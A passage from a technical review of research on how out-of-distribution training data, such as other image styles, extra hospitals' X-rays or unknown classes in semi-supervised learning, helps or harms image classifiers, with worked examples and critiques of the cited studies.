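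They say the most severe corruptions destroy a picture's content. A dog under enough noise no longer looks like a dog, so the picture is no longer benign and its label is wrong. To fix this, they soften the label. If a network trained on clean pictures classifies 60 per cent of pictures correctly under some corruption, the new network's target for a dog under that corruption is 60 per cent "dog", with the other 40 per cent spread evenly over the remaining classes.

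Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *ReSmooth*, explain the harm differently. They looked at pictures produced by strong augmentation and concluded that people can still clearly recognize the class in many of those outside the original distribution. They argue that training on these pictures exactly as on ordinary ones makes the classifier fit the ordinary ones less well. Discarding them would avoid this but would also lose the variety that makes augmentation useful.

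Their method, ReSmooth, first trains a network on unaltered pictures and records its loss on each altered one. The logarithms of the losses form roughly two overlapping bell curves, one for pictures that fit the original distribution and one for pictures that don't. The method uses these curves to calculate w, the probability that a picture fits. It then trains a new network, softening each picture's label in proportion to 1 − w. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report that this improved on several existing augmentation methods, including some that rotate pictures by large angles or shuffle their pieces.

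ReSmooth's success doesn't settle which explanation is right, because pictures whose content has vanished and pictures that are merely unusual both produce a high loss, and ReSmooth softens the labels of both. The difference may not matter much to a developer who only wants better accuracy, but it matters for judging whether benign data caused the harm. On the account of Techapanurak and colleagues, much of the harm did not come from benign data.

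### A second hospital

Data from a new source can differ in class proportions as well as style. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays and treating each as one hospital. Each collection held between 100,000 and 243,000 X-rays. The study used nine yes-or-no labels, seven for particular diseases and two for "any disease" and "no finding". For each label, the researchers trained one network on a single hospital's X-rays and another on those plus a second hospital's. They tested both on new X-rays from the two hospitals.

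One study measured how adding X-rays from a second hospital to the training data changed a classifier's worst-group accuracy. For each label, it divided the test X-rays into four groups, by hospital and by whether the condition was present, and took the lowest of the four accuracies. Adding the second hospital's X-rays lowered this figure in 47 of 108 combinations, which is surprising because the test set included X-rays from that hospital. When the study kept the total number of training X-rays fixed, the share of combinations that got worse rose from 43 to 51 per cent.

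Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that training a network on data from two hospitals improved its average accuracy on a test set from both. But average accuracy can improve even when the network misses more of the sick patients at one hospital, and Compton and colleagues chose their measure to detect such cases.

They attribute the harm to a false clue like the pencil lines. In the largest collection, 6.8 per cent of the X-rays are labelled "pneumonia", against 1.3 per cent in one of the others. In the combined data, an X-ray from the first hospital is therefore about five times as likely to have that label as one from the second. Recognising the hospital lowers the training error, but doesn't help the classifier tell which patients within that hospital are ill.

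Networks could very easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. A network could identify the right collection out of four in 73 per cent of cases from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in the middle of the X-ray, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Networks trained only to recognise disease also learned features that reveal the hospital. A simple classifier could use those features to tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, even ones the network had never seen in training. The same features gave only 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on disease.

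A network that uses the hospital as a clue to disease should get better at recognising sick patients from the hospital with more disease and healthy patients from the hospital with less, but worse on everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 combinations where adding the second hospital's data did harm. Other causes may have contributed, since the hospitals' labelling methods also differed.

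One remedy is to balance the data by removing healthy X-rays from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals have the same share of sick patients. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, but the two-hospital network beat the one-hospital network in only 33 of these. Part of the improvement may come simply from the higher overall share of sick patients in training after healthy X-rays are removed, which should by itself make the network more likely to predict disease.

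Balancing also discards data. In 26 of the 61 combinations where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing gave a worse result than leaving the data unbalanced. It also may not stop the network from using the hospital as a clue to the disease. Matching the overall shares means that the hospital alone doesn't help predict the disease, but the two can still be related given the rest of the X-ray.

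### Aligning the features

A more ambitious remedy is to train the network so that its features no longer reveal the style. Many methods of domain adaptation do this, and they need no labels for the new style. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, examine the approach and test a well-known version called DANN, the domain adversarial neural network. With labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches, it has four parts, which run together:

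1. A feature extractor, made up of the lower layers of the network, turns every picture into a list of numbers.
2. A classifier learns to predict the class from the features of the labelled photographs.
3. A discriminator learns to tell from the features whether a picture is a photograph or a sketch.
4. Training adjusts the extractor to lower the classifier's error and to raise the discriminator's.

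If the training works, the features of photographs and sketches have the same distribution, so the discriminator can only guess which is which. The features must also let the classifier label the photographs correctly, because an extractor could otherwise align the two perfectly by giving every picture the same features, which would be useless. The developer then applies the classifier to the sketches and hopes that what it learned from photographs carries over.

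Alignment reduces the distance between the distributions, which is one term in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. The bound doesn't guarantee that alignment helps, because it also includes the lowest total error that any one classifier can achieve on both distributions. That error can grow as the features change, and the developer can't measure it without labelled sketches.

Zhao and colleagues show this with inputs that are single numbers. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. A rule that assigns class 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ classifies both sets perfectly. If the extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and so align perfectly.

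Class 1 is now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. A source input of −0.25, in class 1, becomes 0.75, and so does a target input of 1.75, in class 0. Any answer a classifier gives for 0.75 is therefore wrong in one of the two domains. The same holds for every other value, so the source and target errors always add up to 100 per cent, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target input. In the animal example, this is like aligning the sketched dogs with the photographed cats.

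In that example both classes are equally common in both domains, and a different alignment would have worked. When the class proportions differ, any perfect alignment forces errors. Suppose again that the 100 photographs show 50 dogs and 50 cats, while the 100 sketches show 90 dogs and 10 cats. If the classifier labels every photograph correctly, it labels 50 of them "dog". If the features have the same distribution in both sets, it must also label 50 of the sketches "dog" and the other 50 "cat". Only 10 sketches show cats, so at least 40 sketched dogs are labelled "cat".

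Allowing some mistakes on the photographs doesn't avoid the problem, because the two error rates always add up to at least 40 percentage points, the difference between the shares of dogs. For example, if the classifier labels 70 photographs and 70 sketches as dogs, it makes at least 20 errors on each set.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound for two classes. Let e_S and e_T be the source and target errors, d_Y the distance between the class proportions and d_Z the distance between the feature distributions. When d_Y is at least as large as d_Z,

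e_S + e_T ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)².

Both distances are Jensen–Shannon distances, which are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For shares of 50 and 90 per cent, d_Y is about 0.38. With perfect alignment, d_Z is 0 and the bound is about 7 percentage points, much less than the 40 that simple counting gives. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest possible, but it still shows the trade-off: bringing the features closer together lowers d_Z and raises the minimum error.

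They also ran DANN on three collections of digits with different class proportions. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. In four pairings, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. That fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that unequal proportions caused the decline, since long training could also match the wrong digits with each other. The decline also doesn't show that adaptation did worse than no adaptation.

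*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the bound that such methods are "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ. This is a fair warning about perfect alignment, but the error it forces can be small. If dogs make up 50 per cent of the photographs and 55 per cent of the sketches, the counting argument shows only that there must be at least 5 percentage points of error, and a network that had never adapted to sketches might easily make more mistakes than that.

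Zhao and colleagues suggest aligning the class proportions too. In the example, a developer could count each photo of a dog 1.8 times and each photo of a cat 0.2 times, so that dogs make up 90 per cent of the weighted photos. Perfect alignment would then no longer force any errors. But it is difficult to find out that 90 per cent of the sketches show dogs when none of them has a label.

Negative transfer occurs when data from another domain leave a model worse at its target task than it would have been without them. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples where training on the source alone beat feature alignment. It argues that forcing the features to match exactly is too strict, particularly when the two domains already partly overlap. The feature extractor may also discard information that the target labels depend on, and the resulting error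 can't be detected without those labels. The same unlabelled target data might have been harmless or helpful under another method.

### Large pre-trained models

A model that has already seen many styles might gain or lose less from another one. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) studied the pre-training itself by training versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on labelled examples of them. The training data came from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, with 5 to 15 million picture–caption pairs from each.

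OOD is harder to define in this setting because web captions don't follow a fixed list of classes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on variants of it, such as sketches and artistic renditions. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on suitably rescaled axes, models trained on different amounts of data from the same source fell on a line. The steeper the line, the less accuracy the models lose on the variant, which the researchers call greater robustness.

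No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the greatest robustness on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual positions and settings. A half-and-half mixture of 15 million pairs from Flickr and LAION, a collection of web pictures, gave a line between those of the two sources rather than combining their strengths. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the half-and-half mixture.

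They explain this with a simplified linear model. Each training source has a direction θ, along which it separates two classes. The slope of the line for an ordinary test and a shifted one is

slope = ρ₂·cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁·cos(θ₁, θ)),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the best directions for the two tests, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clearly the classes stand out in them. The number of training examples does not appear. Combining two sources averages their directions, so the slope comes out between the two.

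Lower robustness does not always mean lower accuracy, however. Suppose the best directions for the two tests are 60 degrees apart and the classes are equally easy to separate in both. The first source's direction is 20 degrees from the ordinary test's, towards the shifted test's, and its slope is 0.82. The second source's direction matches the ordinary test's, and its slope is 0.5. An equal mixture of the two has a slope of about 0.65.

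But the mixture also has twice as many examples as the first source alone. If the first source gives accuracies of 83 per cent on the ordinary test and 78 on the shifted one, the model's formulas give about 91 and 81 for the mixture. The gap between the tests widens, but accuracy rises on both, so the finding that mixing "dilutes" robustness doesn't show that the second source was harmful in the sense used here. The case against mixing is stronger when the number of training examples is fixed, because each pair from the weaker source then replaces one from the better source.

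These experiments used far fewer pairs than the 400 million used to train OpenAI's original CLIP. Nguyen and colleagues expect the pattern to hold at that scale because models trained on more data from one source tend to stay on the same line. The extrapolation is reasonable, but they didn't test mixtures at that scale, and larger collections have since been built.

Benign data have had mixed effects on pre-trained networks. Compton and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and adding the second hospital's data still did harm in 43 per cent of cases. In the DomainNet experiment of Zhang, Fu and colleagues, by contrast, a pre-trained network gained a great deal from the other styles. ImageNet consists mostly of images of everyday objects, so pre-training on it may do little to prepare a network for the differences between X-ray machines.

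### Which new sources have helped

Benign data have helped most clearly when there were too few target data to learn the content from, as in the DomainNet experiment. Hospital records provide similar evidence. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 training records from each. Here "style" means how a hospital's patients and records differ from those of other hospitals. For one hospital, training on another's records instead of its own raised the AUC (also called AUROC), which measures how well the risk scores separate patients who died from those who survived, by 0.06. That hospital had a death rate of only 1.9 per cent, or about 28 deaths in 1,500 records, which may be why its own data were less useful for training.

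Adding one hospital's records to another's had effects ranging from a gain of 0.08 in AUC to small losses. A loss of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from chance, since a test set of 400 patients at a typical hospital contains only 20 to 40 deaths. Larger additions had clearer effects. For one hospital, the AUC was 0.842 with its own data alone, 0.855 with records added from the three most similar hospitals, and 0.826 with records added from the three least similar.

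To measure similarity, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The hospitals are similar if the classifier often confuses their records. This measure predicted the results better than differences in age, sex, race or death rate did, but its correlation with the change in AUC was only −0.30. A developer can use it to help rank candidate sources but still needs to test them. The learner mattered too, as it did with the handwritten characters. For another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar sources.

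The new source also needs a suitable mix of classes. Compton and colleagues found that for most diseases, adding a hospital did more harm the rarer the disease was there compared with the original hospital. The shares of enlarged hearts and pneumonia both varied widely between hospitals, yet adding a hospital almost always helped with an enlarged heart and often did harm with pneumonia. They suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network is less likely to rely on the hospital as a clue. If so, benign data are safest when the content is easy to recognize compared with the style.

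## Do unknown classes among the unlabelled data harm a classifier?

The animal classifier can give a sketch of a dog the right pseudo-label, but any pseudo-label it gives a photograph of a fox will be wrong, because it has no fox class. Training on that photograph may harm the classifier. Developers run this risk whenever they gather unlabelled pictures in bulk. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) give the example of a program meant to tell ten people's faces apart. Its developers have only a few pictures of each person, so they add a large collection of unlabelled faces, hardly any of which belong to the ten.

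### How a fox gets the label "dog"

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, describe a semi-supervised method that several later ones build on. Each training step uses 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled pictures. FixMatch treats every unlabelled picture as follows:

1. It alters the picture slightly, shifting it by up to an eighth of its size and mirroring it half the time. The network then gives each known class a probability.
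2. If the highest probability is at least 95 per cent, that class becomes the picture's pseudo-label. Otherwise the picture adds nothing to the loss at this step.
3. It makes a second, heavily distorted version of the picture, and training adjusts the network to give this version the pseudo-label too.

The loss on the unlabelled pictures is

L_u = (1/N) · Σ 1[max q(u) ≥ 0.95] · (−log p(ŷ | distorted u)).

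Here q(u) is the list of probabilities for the slightly altered picture u, and ŷ is the class with the highest probability. N is the number of unlabelled pictures in the step, and 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Training minimises this loss plus the ordinary loss on the labelled pictures.

The method works well when every unlabelled picture shows a known class. Sohn and colleagues reached 88.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with four labelled pictures per class. They point out that few pictures pass the threshold early in training, when the network's confidence is low, and more pass as the network improves.

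Suppose a fox is among the unlabelled pictures, and the network gives it 97 per cent for "dog". This passes the threshold, so "dog" becomes the fox's pseudo-label. The network gives the distorted version only 60 per cent for "dog", so the fox adds −log 0.6, or about 0.51, to the sum. Training reduces this loss by making red fur and a narrow muzzle count as signs of a dog. Other foxes that had reached only 90 per cent may then pass as well. The developers may not mind if the classifier only becomes more confident in calling foxes dogs, but if it now also labels a ginger cat with pointed ears "dog", its accuracy on the known classes has fallen.

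The threshold gives limited protection because the probabilities of the known classes must add up to 100 per cent, with none reserved for "something else". A fox can therefore get a high value for "dog" because it looks much more like a dog than like a cat, a horse or a cow. Mistakes about unknown classes are also harder to correct. If the network labels a horse "cow", training on the labelled horses helps correct the mistake, but there are no labelled foxes to help when it labels a fox "dog".

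Even fox pictures that the threshold rejects can do some harm, because the formula divides by all N unlabelled pictures, including those that add nothing. If half the pictures show foxes and the threshold rejects every fox, the known animals count for only half as much as they would in a step without foxes.

### Animals, vehicles and the belief in harm

Oliver and colleagues tested what happens when the unlabelled classes differ from the labelled ones. They trained networks to recognise the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, with 400 labelled pictures of each. The unlabelled pictures always came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of these were among the six animals, from all four to none. When none were, the unlabelled pictures showed only aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks.

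When the classes were mismatched, semi-supervised training could do worse than training on the 2,400 labelled pictures alone. Oliver and colleagues called this surprising and concluded that developers may do better to pay for more labels than to collect unlabelled data that are too unrelated to the task. Their network trained only on labelled data was a strong baseline because they had tuned it for 1,000 trials, as many as each semi-supervised method. However, they didn't retune the methods for the mismatched data, and they acknowledge that retuning might have narrowed the gap.

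Another of their experiments suggests that wrong labels do more harm than the unfamiliar pictures. They pre-trained a network on ImageNet, after removing the 252 classes that resembled any in CIFAR-10, and then fine-tuned it on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Its error rate was 12.9 per cent, compared with 20.3 per cent for training on the labelled pictures alone and 13.1 per cent for the best semi-supervised method. Almost all the pre-training pictures belonged to unknown classes, but each was correctly labelled. The comparison is only suggestive, because ImageNet is also much larger than CIFAR-10.

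Many researchers took the harm as established and designed methods to find the unknown classes and discard them or give them less weight. In *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual test for this harm was flawed. It raises the share of unknown classes while keeping the total number of unlabelled pictures fixed. If 5,000 of 10,000 unlabelled pictures show foxes, only 5,000 are left to show the known classes, such as dogs, cats, horses and cows. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from the added foxes or from having fewer pictures of the known animals.

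The same objection applies to the way Oliver and colleagues varied the classes, but not to their comparison with labelled data alone. At worst, taking away useful unlabelled pictures leaves the network with only the labelled ones, so it can't by itself push accuracy below what the network would reach with those alone. The choice of classes might, though, because if the unlabelled pictures include only two of the six animals, the network may learn to name those two too often.

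The fixed total is also realistic for a team that can store or process only so many pictures, because each fox then takes the place of a useful picture. He and colleagues accept that this design has practical value, but it can't show whether removing the foxes from an existing collection would help.

### Adding unknown classes without removing known ones

He and colleagues therefore kept the unlabelled pictures of known classes fixed and varied only the number from unknown classes. In CIFAR-10, they treated aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer as known and the other five classes as unknown. They gave the networks 100 labelled pictures and raised the number of unknown-class pictures from none to all 25,000 in the training set. In CIFAR-100, they used 50 known classes, 50 unknown classes and 1,000 labels. The instructions for their code, published on GitHub as *Re-evaluating the Impact of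 Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on SSL Model*, set the known-class share to 0.2. If the published results used that setting, the networks had 5,000 unlabelled pictures of known classes and up to five unknown-class pictures for each one.

The table gives the percentage of test pictures from known classes that the networks got right, first with no unknown-class pictures and then with all of them.

| Method | What it does with unlabelled pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
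|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | Uses pseudo-labels above a fixed threshold | 61.2 → 36.5 | 44.1 → 17.6 |
| FreeMatch | Adapts the threshold during training | 76.0 → 44.0 | 45.5 → 35.4 |
| FlexMatch | Adapts the threshold to each class | 77.0 → 63.8 | 44.3 → 31.7 |
| SoftMatch | Weights pseudo-labels by confidence | 76.4 → 60.7 | 45.5 → 40.8 |
| UDA | Matches probabilities on altered versions | 64.5 → 55.2 | 38.0 → 39.6 |
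| PseudoLabel | Uses pseudo-labels without heavy distortion | 67.7 → 65.4 | 42.1 → 41.3 |
| ICT | Blends pairs of pictures and expects blended answers | 61.8 → 62.1 | 41.3 → 41.1 |
| Labelled data alone | Ignores them | 61.7 | 42.2 |

He and colleagues conclude in their abstract that unknown classes "do not necessarily impair" semi-supervised learning and may even improve it. This is true, but narrower than it may sound, because most of the methods they tested still lost accuracy under the better control. On CIFAR-10, 13 of 15 methods ended less accurate than they had been without unknown classes, one didn't change, and ICT gained 0.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, 13 of 14 methods ended lower, although several lost less than a point.

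A method can lose accuracy to unknown classes and still be worth using. FlexMatch lost 13 points on CIFAR-10 but remained 2 points above the baseline of training on labelled data alone, so a developer who couldn't remove the unknown classes would still gain a little from the unlabelled data. FreeMatch fell almost 18 points below the baseline, so its user would have done better without the unlabelled data. With all the unknown-class pictures added, nine of the 15 methods were still above the baseline on CIFAR-10 and six were below it.

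On CIFAR-100, all 14 methods ended below the baseline of 42.2 per cent, which was reached without the unlabelled pictures. Six of them were already below it before any unknown classes were added. One of these six, UDA, rose from 38.0 to 39.6 per cent when they were added, the largest gain from unknown classes in the main results. Because UDA still ended below the baseline, this gain is weak support for the idea that unknown classes can improve a classifier.

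ICT's stability is also weak evidence of robustness. Without unknown classes, it was only 0.1 points better than labelled data alone on CIFAR-10, so it had almost no gain to lose. PseudoLabel is a better example of a robust method. It gained 6 points from the unlabelled pictures and kept nearly 4 of those points after all the unknown classes were added.

PseudoLabel gives wrong labels to unknown classes too, so wrong labels alone don't explain FixMatch's collapse. FixMatch's heavy distortion of the pictures may contribute. If PseudoLabel trains on a picture of a fox that it already rates 97 per cent likely to be a dog, the loss is only about 0.03, compared with 0.51 for the distorted fox in the earlier example, so the wrong label changes the network much less. He and colleagues also attribute PseudoLabel's robustness to its very small loss on unlabelled pictures. They blame FixMatch's sensitivity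 on its fixed threshold, but that explanation fits the results less well, since FreeMatch adapts its threshold and lost even more on CIFAR-10.

All these figures are averages of three runs, and He and colleagues don't report the spread. Half of FreeMatch's loss on CIFAR-10 came in the last step, when the unknown-class pictures increased from 80 to 100 per cent of those available, so one failed run could have contributed a lot. FixMatch's starting point of 61.2 per cent is also odd, because it was no better than training on labelled data alone, whereas Sohn and colleagues reached 88.6 per cent on all ten classes with fewer labels. The two studies used different networks and training set-ups, and a better-trained FixMatch might lose more or less than 25 points.

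### Which unknown classes, and how many

He and colleagues also used a fifth of the available unknown-class pictures and varied which classes they came from. Most methods did better when the pictures came from all five unknown classes than when they came from trucks alone. For example, virtual adversarial training (VAT), which trains a network to resist tiny changes to its inputs, was 67.7 per cent accurate with five unknown classes and 60.6 per cent with trucks alone. Perhaps a classifier tends to put pictures from a single unknown class into one known class, which badly distorts it, while pictures from several unknown classes do less damage to each of more known classes, but He and colleagues didn't test this.

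FixMatch did the opposite. Adding trucks to the unlabelled data raised its accuracy from 61.2 to 71.0 per cent, while adding the same number of frogs lowered it to 50.4. Trucks might have seemed likely to be among the most harmful classes, because they look like cars, one of the known classes. The result may be partly due to chance or to FixMatch's weak starting point. If it holds up, one unknown class can help a method while another harms it, and knowing that the data are malign isn't enough to predict the effect.

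He and colleagues conclude that the methods are most sensitive to the number of unknown-class pictures. They measure sensitivity by adding up how far accuracy at each setting lies from its average over all settings. The average total is 0.170 for the number of pictures, 0.097 for the number of classes, 0.081 for the choice of class and 0.040 for how unevenly the classes are represented. But the first total covers seven settings and the others five. Dividing each total by its number of settings gives about 2.4, 1.9, 1.6 and 0.8 percentage points, so the number of pictures still ranks first, but by a smaller margin.

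### Can stable accuracy hide damage?

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, also kept the known-class pictures fixed, and they repeated each test with five random seeds. All ten classes of CIFAR-10 were known, and the networks had only 40 labelled pictures and 50,000 unlabelled ones. The researchers then added pictures from other collections, up to half of the unlabelled data. The table gives accuracy when the added pictures made up half, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

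| Added pictures | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 ± 4.3 | 79.2 ± 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5 ± 2.1 | 64.3 ± 1.8 |
| STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) | 63.4 ± 5.9 | 68.4 ± 4.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 70.5 ± 5.6 | 69.4 ± 4.4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 67.8 ± 2.5 | 70.5 ± 4.7 |
| Random noise | 69.0 ± 3.5 | 71.0 ± 5.8 |

FixMatch lost nearly 9 points with CIFAR-100, about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss. With house numbers it lost 0.8 points, far less than the variation between runs. FlexMatch started highest, but it didn't lose the least. It lost between 8 and 15 points with every source in the table, including random noise.

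In small amounts, the least related pictures may have helped. When they made up a tenth of the unlabelled data, FixMatch's average accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher than without them, whether they showed house numbers, digits, noise or textures. This resembles the dip in error that De Silva and colleagues found with labelled data. But all four comparisons use the same five runs without added pictures, and if those runs happened to score low, every source would look helpful. FlexMatch showed no such gain from house numbers or textures, the only two sources for which Chen and colleagues report its accuracy at that proportion.

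Adding unfamiliar pictures can make a network train on each known-class picture less often, even if the number of known-class pictures stays the same. Chen and colleagues used 448 unlabelled pictures in every step and the same number of steps in every run. When half the unlabelled data come from elsewhere, only about 224 pictures in a typical step show known classes, so the network sees each known-class picture half as often. Training was also short, at about 51,000 steps compared with more than a million in the original FixMatch experiments. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from too little training on the known classes, and longer training might recover it. The test by He and colleagues would have the same problem if they also fixed the number of steps.

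Chen and colleagues' main claim is that accuracy can stay stable while unknown classes damage the training process, which they call "accuracy masking". Their clearest sign of damage is the class concentration index. It takes the average probability p̄_c that the network gives to each of K classes over a batch of unlabelled pictures, and measures how far these averages are from equal:

CCI = Σ p̄_c · log(K · p̄_c).

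The index is 0 when the network uses all classes equally and rises as it favours a few. Adding house numbers raised FixMatch's index from 0.14 to 0.55 but barely changed its accuracy.

This doesn't show that the classifier got worse at its task, because the batch includes the house numbers. Suppose the network spreads the known-class pictures evenly over the ten classes and puts every house number into one of them. That class has an average probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05, which gives an index of about 0.63. The network could reach this value without making any extra mistakes on the known classes.

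Chen and colleagues also compare figures from different points in training. Their accuracy figure is the network's best on the test set at any point, while the index is an average over the last ten epochs. If accuracy peaked and then fell, the best figure would not show the fall, so masking may partly result from reporting peak accuracy. A developer without a large labelled test set also couldn't identify the peak. Accuracy at the end of training would be a more direct check for hidden damage than an index that includes the unknown classes.

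When Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the known data, adding images of house numbers to the unlabelled data lowered FixMatch's accuracy from 43.2 to 39.2 per cent, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.3. The fall is about three times as large as the variation between runs, although they describe accuracy in this test as "largely stable".

### Near and far unknown classes

Given how FixMatch works, near-OOD data should do more harm than far-OOD data. A picture of a fox is more likely than one of a lorry to reach the 95 per cent threshold for "dog", and the classifier needs the features that foxes share with dogs. Chen and colleagues' results mostly fit this. For most methods, however, He and colleagues report the opposite, and they conclude that unknown classes do less damage the more closely they resemble the known ones.

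Both studies tested three of the same methods with handwritten digits as far data. The near and far columns below for He and colleagues are averages over five tests, each adding one unknown class from CIFAR-10 (near) or one kind of digit (far). Chen and colleagues took their near data from CIFAR-100.

| Study and method | No unknown classes | Near | Far (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, FixMatch | 61.2 | 58.2 | 69.7 |
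| Chen and colleagues, FixMatch | 71.3 | 62.5 | 67.8 |
| He and colleagues, FlexMatch | 77.0 | 66.0 | 60.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, FlexMatch | 79.2 | 64.3 | 70.5 |
| He and colleagues, SoftMatch | 76.4 | 68.0 | 64.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, SoftMatch | 72.7 | 60.0 | 68.3 |

In both studies, FixMatch did better with digits than with near data, but their results conflict for FlexMatch and SoftMatch. Of the 14 methods that He and colleagues tested this way, ten had a lower average with digits than with near classes, three had a higher average, and one showed no difference.

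He and colleagues support their conclusion with mixup, a technique that blends known-class pictures. They argue that such blends are the nearest possible unknown class and clearly help. But mixup's success is little evidence of what happens when a network labels a dog "cat", because a blend of a cat and a deer contains familiar content and mixup blends the labels to match.

In *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*, Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues (2020) suggest that batch normalisation may explain why far data can harm a classifier. They trained small networks with VAT on artificial points in two crescent-shaped classes. Unknown points near the boundary between the classes moved it substantially, while distant ones had little effect. When the network used batch normalisation, distant points also did substantial damage.

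Unknown pictures can harm a classifier through batch normalisation, even if they never pass a confidence threshold. Batch normalisation, a common part of image networks, rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch. Suppose a signal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for known classes, and half the batch is unknown pictures with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. The whole batch then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. After rescaling, the known pictures average −0.9 instead of 0, and the differences between them shrink by more than half. The network also stores running averages of these statistics for later use, so the distortion can carry over into deployment.

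He and colleagues' results for VAT are consistent with this. Its accuracy was 71.0 per cent without unknown classes, 63.4 with near ones and 57.1 with digits, which is lower than with labelled data alone. However, the standard versions of the networks in both studies use batch normalisation, so its presence alone can't explain why their results differ. How each program batches labelled and unlabelled pictures could matter, but neither study tested that.

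Several other differences could have contributed. He and colleagues had 20 labelled pictures per known class and Chen and colleagues had four, so the second set of networks had less labelled data to offset any effect of the near pictures. The near data differed even more, since He and colleagues added one class at a time from the same collection as the known classes, while Chen and colleagues added 100 classes from another collection. The two studies also used different networks.

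Researchers define "near" in different ways. Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues measure distance from the classifier's boundary. Chen and colleagues use an existing grouping of datasets, which they check by comparing the meanings of the class names. A handwritten 1 is unrelated in meaning to an aeroplane, but a network that has never seen digits might place it close to the aeroplanes, or on the boundary between two classes.

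Chen and colleagues suggest that FixMatch's confidence threshold keeps most far data out, but their measurements don't support this as the reason the house numbers did much less harm than the CIFAR-100 pictures. Late in training, the CIFAR-100 pictures passed the threshold at 0.022 times the rate of known-class pictures, and the house numbers at 0.028 times. The threshold stopped nearly all of both, and slightly more of the CIFAR-100 pictures. The CIFAR-100 pictures may have passed more often early in training, when the network was still learning the classes, but the averages from late in training can't show this.

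The STL-10 results are not a clean test of unknown classes, because nine of STL-10's ten labelled classes, all but monkeys, are also in CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues don't state which part of STL-10 they used, but they needed 50,000 pictures to make it half of the unlabelled data, and the labelled part has only 13,000. Unless they repeated pictures, most must have come from the unlabelled part, which mixes the same classes with other animals and vehicles. Some of the pictures they counted as unknown therefore probably showed known classes, such as dogs and ships. The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence that near-OOD data do harm, since all four methods that Chen and colleagues tested lost between 9 and 15 points.

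## Can data from unknown classes be made useful?

A picture of a fox with the pseudo-label "dog" can harm a classifier because training treats the wrong label as correct. A developer who knows that the picture shows an unknown class can instead train on it by assigning equal probability to every known class, giving it a known label at random, or putting it in a separate class. Each method has raised accuracy in some conditions.

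### Three labels for one fox

Suppose a network trained to classify dogs, cats and horses assigns a photograph of a fox probabilities of 70 per cent for "dog", 20 for "cat" and 10 for "horse". The usual training loss is the sum of −t·log p over the classes, where t is the probability that the label assigns to a class and p is the probability that the network assigns to it. Training reduces this loss by pushing the network's score for each class up or down in proportion to t − p. The table gives the loss and the three pushes.

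| Label for the fox | Loss | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.36 | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Uniform (one third each) | 1.42 | −0.37 | +0.13 | +0.23 |
| Random, "dog" drawn | 0.36 | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Random, "cat" drawn | 1.61 | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| Random, "horse" drawn | 2.30 | −0.70 | −0.20 | +0.90 |
| Random, average of the three | 1.42 | −0.37 | +0.13 | +0.23 |

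The label "dog" gives the lowest loss but trains the network to assign an even higher probability to the wrong class. The uniform label brings the three probabilities closer together until each is a third. At that point the loss is at its minimum of log 3, or about 1.10, and no longer pushes the probabilities in any direction.

A random label has the same average effect as a uniform one if the developer draws a new label each time the picture comes up. But even when each class has a probability of one third, each draw still pushes the class drawn up by 0.67 and the other two down by 0.33. If the developer draws once and keeps the result, the fox has a fixed, wrong label, which a large network can memorise.

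### Uniform labels

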